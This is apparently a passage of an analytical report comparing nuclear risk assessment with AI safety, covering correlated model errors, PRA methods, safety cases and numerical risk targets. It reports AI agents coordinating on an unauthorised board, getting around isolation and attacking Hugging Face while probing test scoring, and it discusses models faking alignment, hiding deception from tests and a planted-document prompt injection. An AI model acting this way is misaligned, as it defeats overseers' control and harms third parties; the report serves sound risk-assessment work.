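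Game theory treats the attacker's choice as a response to the defender's. According to the National Academies, a game-theoretic analysis can be no better than the analyst's knowledge of what the adversaries know, want and have. Some of these methods are better suited to analyzing a single well-studied government than opportunistic terrorists.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, much as a nuclear plant has a second diesel generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more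 accurate models, even those from different companies.

The 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together, as the beta factor does. It still matters for checking, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader.

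*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so a match on 82% is not evidence of similarity. Goel and colleagues counted only agreement beyond the level expected by chance, and treated two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, mistakes grew more similar as capability rose. They worry that people will rely more on AI checkers as errors become harder to spot, just as the checkers' blind spots become more alike. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which are very different from supervising an agent at work.

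In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and looked for questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure shared by all 67 models.

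Still, whatever the data show, Chen is right mathematically that tests on pairs can't establish how often three or more safeguards fail together. Three safeguards could each fail half the time, with every pair failing together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. All three might then fail together a quarter of the time, with exactly one failing the rest of the time. Or all three might never fail together, with none failing a quarter of the time and exactly two failing the rest of the time. Tests on pairs would give the same results in both cases.

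Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about equal in size, averaging their forecasts shrinks the typical error by only 8%. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would shrink it by 32%. However, the human figure comes from other research, and some events surprise every forecaster, so part of the models' correlation may have little to do with how companies built them.

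### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Answering exam questions is only loosely related to the failures that worry AI safety researchers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked directly whether methods for making AI behave well would fail under the same conditions. Combining methods is attractive, they explain, because ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the techniques always failed together, the chance of all ten failing would still be one in ten.

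If just 1% of each technique's failures had a cause that defeated all ten (a beta factor of 0.01), all ten would fail together about one time in 1,000, ten million times as often as if their failures were independent.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models: rewarding a model according to human ratings, rewarding it according to another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three. One of these conditions is a model that, during training, only pretends to share its developers' aims. Another is a task on which judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, which makes the ratings unreliable.

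Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering adjusts the activity inside a model that corresponds to ideas such as honesty, and doesn't depend on a judge. But both are vulnerable if a model learns to behave well in training but not in new situations. Of the seven techniques in Dung and Mai's table, only Scientist AI avoids this problem, and they think companies will be reluctant to pay for it.

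The table is based on two researchers' judgements rather than failure rates, and Dung and Mai call the work exploratory. It is more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating risk. Tests can also overturn such judgements. Goel and colleagues mention unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two have much the same effect. A PRA that multiplied separate failure rates for the two would have counted one safeguard twice.

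### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 combined a shared failure with a search. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

If each agent had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of joining such an attack, one or two out of 1,200 would have done so. Tests of single agents can't rule out a result like the one in July, because agents with similar training may react similarly to the same situation, and one agent can pass a method to the rest. The total of 700 doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Isolation should have kept one agent's failure from spreading to the others, but the agents got around it.

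In a nuclear plant, equipment fails by accident and people search for weaknesses, but here the AI agents under test did the searching. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, so the attack needed no human saboteur. The safeguards around an AI agent may therefore have to withstand a search for weaknesses even when nobody outside is attacking, and a failure rate from ordinary use would be a poor guide to how well they would withstand it.

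### Hidden failures

A shared failure is more dangerous when nobody knows that one of the safeguards has already failed. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, Rogero, who used to work in risk assessment at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it's needed.

Engineers find hidden failures by testing standby equipment. Suppose a valve jams once in ten years on average and nobody notices until the next inspection. With yearly inspections, the valve is out of order about 5% of the time, since a jam lasts half a year on average. Monthly inspections cut this to about 0.4%.

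That method relies on the inspection revealing the fault. Rogero worries that AI developers can make their tests stop doing this. If a model deceives people in a test that gives it a reason to, the failure is evident and developers can investigate it. If they then train the model to pass the test, they may remove the deception or teach the model to hide it, and the test results look the same either way. More frequent testing wouldn't help, just as inspecting the valve every month wouldn't help if it always opened during inspections. The problem is worse when models can recognise tests.

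Training against tests does not always produce hidden failures, and developers can look for signs of them using tests kept out of training. But independence matters here too, because the held-out tests have to differ from the training tests in ways that would expose failures the training tests miss.

### What partly independent safeguards are worth

A second safeguard is useful even when some failures are shared. In the diesel example with shared failures, the second engine cuts total power losses from 150 to 12 in 100,000 years, a 13-fold improvement. That is less than the 33-fold improvement a designer might have expected, but the engine is still worth buying. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using different versions of a program gives some gain in reliability over using one.

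The gain from redundancy can be small for AI. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, about 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

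Adding weaker models can reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer.

A company that claims its safeguards are independent could start by running them on the same cases and counting joint failures. Nogueira and colleagues give a simple benchmark. If two safeguards miss F₁ and F₂ cases out of T, independence predicts

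F₁ × F₂ / T

joint misses. Two monitors that each miss 50 of 1,000 harmful actions should both miss two or three. If they both miss 20, their failures are strongly linked. Some harmful actions are harder to spot than others, which by itself makes monitors fail together, so testers should also compare cases of similar difficulty. For the overall risk, though, the joint misses count whatever the reason for them.

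Buying monitors from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring independence again after every model update. It also notes that a group of monitors can't correct a fault in their shared specification. If they all use the same incomplete definition of harm, they will all let through the harms it omits.

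Safeguards that work in different ways justify more confidence, as the surviving diesel at Fukushima showed. A limit on which files an agent can open doesn't depend on a language model detecting a problem, so it needn't share a monitor's blind spots. Someone would still have to check for a shared weakness like Fukushima's flooded switchgear, such as a single administrator password that can turn off both the limit and the monitor.

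Low joint failure rates also take a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that two monitors together miss fewer than one harmful action in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test cases without a joint miss, and the cases would have to resemble those in real use. No random sample can establish the failure rate under deliberate attack. The company could instead tell skilled people and capable models exactly how each safeguard works, let them search for a way past all the safeguards at once, and publish how long they tried and what they found. A week without success would be weak evidence about an attacker who has a year, but better evidence than the product of the two monitors' separate failure rates.

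## Attempts to carry out probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers estimate risk from counted failures of pumps, valves and diesel generators. An AI model has no such parts, but in 2025 two groups published similar methods for estimating its risks. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment made a tool that uses rough probabilities to survey everything a system might do. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in detail.

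### Surveying a whole system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual method does not work for AI. An engineer can diagram a power grid and combine the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways that no diagram includes. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

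Their assessors start from a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the tools and access a system has, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that it could harm

For each aspect, the assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They consider harm from competence, such as a well-planned attack on a power grid, and harm from incompetence, such as bad decisions by an AI that helps run a nuclear plant. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects because knowledge of hacking, for example, matters more in a system with privileged access to a network.

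The assessors then trace a path from the aspect to the harm. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to the files it consults when answering questions. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system retrieves it during routine work and forwards private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Assessors can work forward along the path, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree.

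Assessors place each scenario in broad bands of severity and likelihood instead of giving exact figures. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for other kinds of damage. Likelihood level 8 covers anything with at least a one-in-ten chance, and each level from 7 down to 1 is ten times less likely than the one above.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 10% chance that somebody misuses it, and a 4% chance that the misuse kills at least 700 people. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, which is likelihood level 6. Combined with severity level 3, this gives a risk level of 5 on the framework's scale from 0 to 9. Doubling all three probabilities would multiply the result by eight but raise the risk level only to 6. Using bands therefore makes the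 risk level less sensitive to errors in the inputs than a precise estimate would be.

The grid's risk levels roughly follow expected deaths. A one-in-100 chance of 40,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 500 million deaths, which give 400 and 500 expected deaths, both get a risk level of 7. But likelihood level 1 stops at one in 100 million and level 0 starts at one in a trillion, so an event with a probability between the two has no likelihood level. For the worst catastrophes, choosing level 0 instead of level 1 lowers the risk level from 6 to 0.

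The assessment produces a report card with the highest risk level for each group of aspects, a grid counting the scenarios in each band, and a log of the assessors' evidence and assumptions. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest estimate, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. Unlike a core damage frequency, the report card doesn't add the scenarios' probabilities together. If ten separate scenarios each have a one-in-500 chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 50, but the card would show the same level for ten as for one.

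Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. When they published the tool, it was a spreadsheet in early user testing, and they left the question of how consistently different teams would use it for later studies.

### From one ransomware scenario to a damage estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe SaferAI's nine scenarios, which range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. In the one they studied most closely, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steal its data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom.

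The model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

To estimate the attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Its 14 categories include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other computers. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success in the previous step.

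To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year. An attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The chance of completing all five steps is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so the annual damage is about $78 million. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 70%, the overall chance more than doubles, to 16.8%, and the damage rises to $168 million. If AI also attracts another 50 groups, the damage reaches $252 million.

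Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. To measure how capable an attacker's AI was, they chose two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (which uses 40 real software flaws). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and took the hardest one an AI could complete as the indicator of its ability.

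No data connect these scores to real attacks, so the team asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the link. A typical question was how likely the criminals would be to complete a certain step with an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had 50 such questions to answer. For each one they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by forecasters with outstanding records, and answered again. SaferAI says this one scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

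The team put the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which and attaches probabilities to each. They then ran the same kind of repeated simulation that reactor analysts use for uncertain inputs, but took all the values for each run from one randomly chosen expert.

### Results and their uncertainty

Human experts were too expensive for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where both methods were used, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these figures are multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times the AI's. The five simulated specialists also disagreed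 less than the real ones did, perhaps because they were all the same model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. That AI solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

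In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated specialists expected current tools to hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI estimates, which removed the rare, very large values that raise the average. The same flaw lowered individual factors in several other scenarios.

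The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and a few very high estimates pulled their average above the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think comparisons within the models can help set priorities. Without AI, for example, the ransomware gang was more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges than at moving to other computers, while with late-2025 AI, moving to other computers became the more likely point of failure. A defender could use that comparison without trusting the total risk estimate, much as reactor owners use the ranking of weaknesses in their own risk assessments.

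SaferAI also acknowledges that its models treat the factors as independent and that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. Assuming independence can underestimate the average damage. For example, the number of attacks and the loss per attack might each have an equal chance of being normal or three times normal. Each averages twice the normal value, so if they are independent, the damage averages four times normal. If they always rise together, the damage is either normal or nine times normal, which averages five times normal. Drawing the estimates for all the factors from one expert at a time preserves some of this link, because an expert who expects more attacks may also expect bigger losses, but it doesn't capture the way large ransoms attract more criminals. The models also assume that defences stay the same and that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI.

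### Asking for the answer directly

When SaferAI presented this work online, one critic replied that experts would probably give better estimates if asked directly how much damage to expect. A reactor's risk model is useful because it uses plentiful data on parts to estimate the risk of a rare accident. In SaferAI's model, most of the numbers for AI's effect are opinions, so multiplying them may add little.

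The critic also thought the multiplication left out factors that could completely change the answer. Attacks might become much more common once a method proved very profitable, defenders might spend more after heavy losses, and criminals might run out of easy targets. Experts making a direct estimate could account for all of these factors, and could work from a full description of an AI model instead of its benchmark scores.

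SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and it cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. It conceded that combining the answers might undo this advantage. The critic gave the agreement little weight, arguing that if experts agree on every factor but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together, and a model built by the organisers hides that disagreement.

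SaferAI's stronger defence is that a written model lets readers see where the risk comes from and which assumption a sceptic rejects. The critic agreed that experts should explain their forecasts for this reason, but they can do so without multiplying factors together. Researchers could test the two approaches by asking one group of experts to estimate the factors and another to estimate the total for the same scenario, then comparing both results with the losses that followed.

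Since then SaferAI has begun applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also plans to study loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, but it accepts that this is very different from the nuclear case and is taking a more qualitative approach. The cyber method estimates how much AI multiplies an existing rate of attacks, which doesn't work for something that has never happened because the existing rate is zero.

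### Combining guarantees with probabilities

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, examined how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations handle risk. All five fields combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which must hold however unlikely the event is. For example, a reactor must survive a large pipe break. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same mixture for AI, with guarantees against the worst events and probabilities for everything else. In their outline, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

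Safety guarantees are harder to give for an AI model than for a reactor. Engineers can promise that a reactor will survive a broken pipe because they designed it and understand the physics, whereas developers train a model without a blueprint of its internal logic. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI. In the meantime, guarantees about a model's surroundings, such as that its computer has no physical connection to a network, seem more achievable. Software barriers are weaker than physical separation, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

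### Safety cases

Risk estimates can also serve as evidence in a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models, because their writers don't try to find every route to harm or to estimate how likely each one is. Wisakanto and colleagues add that someone trying to make a convincing argument may define the system's use too narrowly, and that one false claim can undermine the whole case.

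Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think safety cases are a sound method, but that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. They record the hazards they found and what they changed in response. AI safety cases mostly argue, after training, that tests found nothing too dangerous to release. Passing tests would not be enough to show that an aircraft is safe. In one published outline of an AI safety case, the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks was based directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was enough.

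OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases before large training runs would partly address this complaint, because a company would have to make its argument while it could still change the design. But the evidence would have to come from earlier models and forecasts, which don't reliably predict what a new model can do. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. A case written before training would meet that objection only if the company kept updating it through release and use.

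Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful. He thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They share his worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

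## Numerical safety targets for reactors and for AI

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, so someone has to decide how safe is enough. US regulators licensed reactors for decades without a numerical safety target. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the term, and officials relied on cautious design. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two official inquiries told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC adopted numerical goals in August 1986.

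### The US safety goals

According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commissioners first stated two goals in words. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. They then set two numerical objectives:

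- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Later industry guidance converts these to 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer.

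Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, so a plant next to a city faces the same limits as one next to a village. Neither covers land contamination, though NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much harm it could do. After Fukushima, the commissioners again decided against a separate goal for property damage.

### From the goals to the benchmarks

The number of nearby residents an accident would kill depends on the wind, the evacuation and other factors that are hard to predict, so the NRC mostly uses two benchmarks that are easier to calculate. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

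Simple arithmetic connects the benchmarks to the goals. If one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a release frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. If such a release has a 1 in 20 chance of killing an average neighbour, that neighbour's risk is 5 in 10 million a year, which equals the limit. NRC staff used existing risk assessments to choose a release benchmark that would meet the objective for prompt deaths without being needlessly strict.

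The 1986 policy had earlier proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define the term. The staff tried for years to find a workable definition. They gave up in 1993, when they concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

For new plants, the US industry set itself a core damage target of 1 in 100,000, and the IAEA's safety advisory group has recommended the same figure. The NRC's commissioners praised the industry's target in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement.

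### How regulators use the numbers

The commissioners also decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In 2001 they declined to write the two benchmarks into the safety goal policy, which hasn't changed since 1986. In US law, a plant that complies with the regulations is presumed to be safe enough. The goals are mainly a test of the regulations. If plants that comply still pose too much risk, the regulations need changing.

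The benchmarks matter more when a plant's owner wants to change something, such as how long a pump can be out of service. In its Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC explains how it treats changes that would make core damage more frequent:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC will consider it, even without a calculation of the plant's total |
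| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider it |

The guide describes the lines between these categories as "intentionally blurry". Owners have to compare the mean of their estimate with the benchmarks. In the diesel example, uncertainty raised the mean well above the median, so under this rule uncertainty makes the benchmarks harder to meet.

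A new licensing route may give risk estimates a larger role. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants must use comprehensive risk metrics to show an appropriate level of safety. They must also show defence in depth and meet a fixed radiation limit for the accidents the plant is designed to withstand.

### The limit attributed to Arthur Compton

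People who want a numerical limit for AI often take one from the Manhattan Project rather than from reactors. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Rogero, the former ExxonMobil risk assessor, repeats in his essay for MIRI the story that Arthur Compton would have left the project if the chance of such a reaction exceeded three in a million.

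A 1946 Los Alamos report, which Teller co-wrote, sets out the calculation. Fusion would heat the air, but electrons in the hot gas would radiate energy away, so the reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the gas lost it. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion and release the largest plausible amount of energy. Even so, losses were at least 1.6 times gains at every temperature they considered, so the ratio of gains to losses never exceeded about 0.63. A runaway needed a ratio above 1, much as growth in a reactor needs a k above 1. Even to reach 0.63, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to billions of degrees.

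The story about Compton is less well supported than the physics. It comes from the writer Pearl Buck's account of an interview in 1959, in which Compton recalled that the calculated chance was slightly below his limit. The 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses and concludes that the air won't ignite, but it gives no such probability. If anyone arrived at about three in a million, they must have been expressing their confidence in the calculation.

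It is hard to be that confident in any calculation. If there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a one-in-100 chance that the air would ignite given such a mistake, the total risk would be one in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit, even if their calculation showed no risk. One in 1,000 isn't obviously too pessimistic, since the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged the behaviour of lithium-7 only eight years after the report. The report recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

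### Proposals for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has often compared the lack of rules for AI with the licensing of nuclear plants. He argues that developers should have to show their systems are safe before using them, and that a risk of extinction calls for a far stricter standard than a risk of meltdown. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. He hoped that agreement on a figure among several companies would help governments agree on safety rules.

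Rogero compares the risks of AI with those that other industries accept. He writes that the largest single risk managers routinely accept in a well-run US refinery is roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death, about the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands of people, companies demand much lower probabilities and several layers of protection.

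Rogero then places human extinction on the same grid, using the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The survey asked about permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so estimates for extinction alone would presumably be lower. Even so, the result is far outside the range of an ordinary matrix. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would reduce a 5% risk to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, still at least 17 times Compton's limit.

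Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a more practical proposal in a 2024 paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI. A risk threshold is the level above which risk is unacceptable. For example, a company might promise that its model won't raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that would call for stronger safeguards if a model had it. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

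This resembles the NRC's use of core damage frequency as a substitute for the risk to neighbours. But the NRC could check its substitute, because risk assessments had estimated how often core damage would lead to a release and how many people a release would harm. AI companies have no comparable evidence that staying below a capability threshold keeps the risk of catastrophe below any particular level. SaferAI's cyberattack models are an early attempt to link capability to risk, though they depend heavily on expert opinion.

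### How units change the comparison

A 5% chance of extinction looks 500 times worse than a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. The reactor figure is for one reactor in one year. About 400 reactors operate worldwide, and if each were exactly at the benchmark, the expected number of accidents would be

400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 a year

or one every 25 years. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one core-damage accident somewhere would be about 80%. (This isn't a forecast, since many plants' estimates are well below the benchmark.) At the stricter figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance over 40 years would be about 15%.

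The survey's estimate is for the whole field of AI, and Rogero warns that it isn't an annual risk from a single project. The 5% can therefore be compared with the 80%, but the lower figure doesn't make AI the safer technology, because extinction kills everyone, while most core-damage accidents kill few people or none.

Each person's annual risk of death is a fairer basis for comparison, and it's what the NRC's health objectives limit. If the 5% refers only to extinction and is spread evenly over 50 years, everyone on Earth would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, some 2,000 times the NRC's limit for prompt death among people living near a plant. Spreading the same 5% over five years would make the annual risk ten times higher. Even if the experts' median were a thousand times too high, the annual risk over 50 years would still be about twice the limit.

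This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, as Rogero says his own comparison does. The NRC's second goal partly accounts for benefits, because it compares nuclear power with other ways of generating the same electricity. An equivalent test for AI would be whether people could get most of the benefits from less dangerous systems.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A further objection is that the two kinds of number rest on different evidence. Analysts calculate a core damage frequency largely from records of how often equipment fails, whereas an extinction probability is a degree of belief about an event that can happen only once, so there are no past cases to count.

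Reactor estimates also contain a good deal of belief. The NRC accepts that the range analysts give for a failure rate can express their degree of belief, assuming their model is right. It also recognises uncertainty about whether they have chosen the right model, for instance of how operators behave, and whether they have left something out. The NRC's guide gives the example of a company's organisation, whose influence on safety existing methods can't explicitly measure.

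For reactors, equipment records limit how far reasonable analysts can disagree about large parts of the calculation. With AI, nearly all the disagreement is about which model is right and what it omits. Suppose three experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is 18%. A regulator who followed the NRC's practice of using means and gave the three equal weight would have to use 18%, although two of them put the risk at 5% or less. Someone who thinks the third expert's argument is wrong should dispute the argument, because averaging the estimates can't show whether it is right.

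### Whether worse outcomes need stricter limits

The simplest argument for a stricter limit on AI is that society should accept equal expected harm from each source of risk. Suppose a regulator tolerates a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is an expected toll of 0.001 deaths a year. An event that would kill all eight billion people has the same expected toll if its probability is about one in eight trillion a year.

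Some people would go further, because one disaster that kills 1,000 people seems worse than 1,000 separate deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. Under that rule, the limit for extinction would be another 24 times stricter. The NRC left this weighting out of its 1986 goals. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which no reactor accident could do.

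Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that this reasoning distorts the arithmetic. Almost any sacrifice seems justified to prevent extinction, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. The objection is strong when the probability is tiny. Nobody could show that a new technology had less than a one-in-eight-trillion chance per year of ending humanity, so a regulator who applied that limit consistently would have to ban almost everything. Compton's limit of three in a million is far looser, equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

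The objection is weaker against estimates of 5% or 10%. Those exceed the limits that industries apply to ordinary accidents, so the case for action doesn't need an extreme multiplier. Critics have to argue that the estimates are too high by a very large factor. That may be true, and Homeland Security Newswire is right to ask for evidence from people who make alarming claims about AI.

However, the paper's own example complicates that demand. The paper praises the Manhattan Project physicists for investigating whether the atmosphere could ignite until they had enough evidence to support a decision. But those physicists tried to show that the air wouldn't burn, rather than waiting for proof that it would, and they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nuclear licensing also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

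Reactor regulators have also had to consider how low an accident frequency anyone can demonstrate. In 1980 the advisory committee set its goal for a large-scale fuel melt at 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, partly because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show a much lower frequency with high confidence. It added a separate limit on how often a melt could lead to a large release, so that the public's safety wouldn't depend on one very small number. AI companies could likewise set separate limits for how often a model attempts something dangerous and how often their safeguards fail to stop it, provided they measured how often the two happened together.

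### What AI companies publish

AI companies mostly publish capability thresholds, test results and descriptions of their safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is a doubling of the pace of progress, and the company doesn't state the probability of disaster above or below it. METR called the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models low, but one reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

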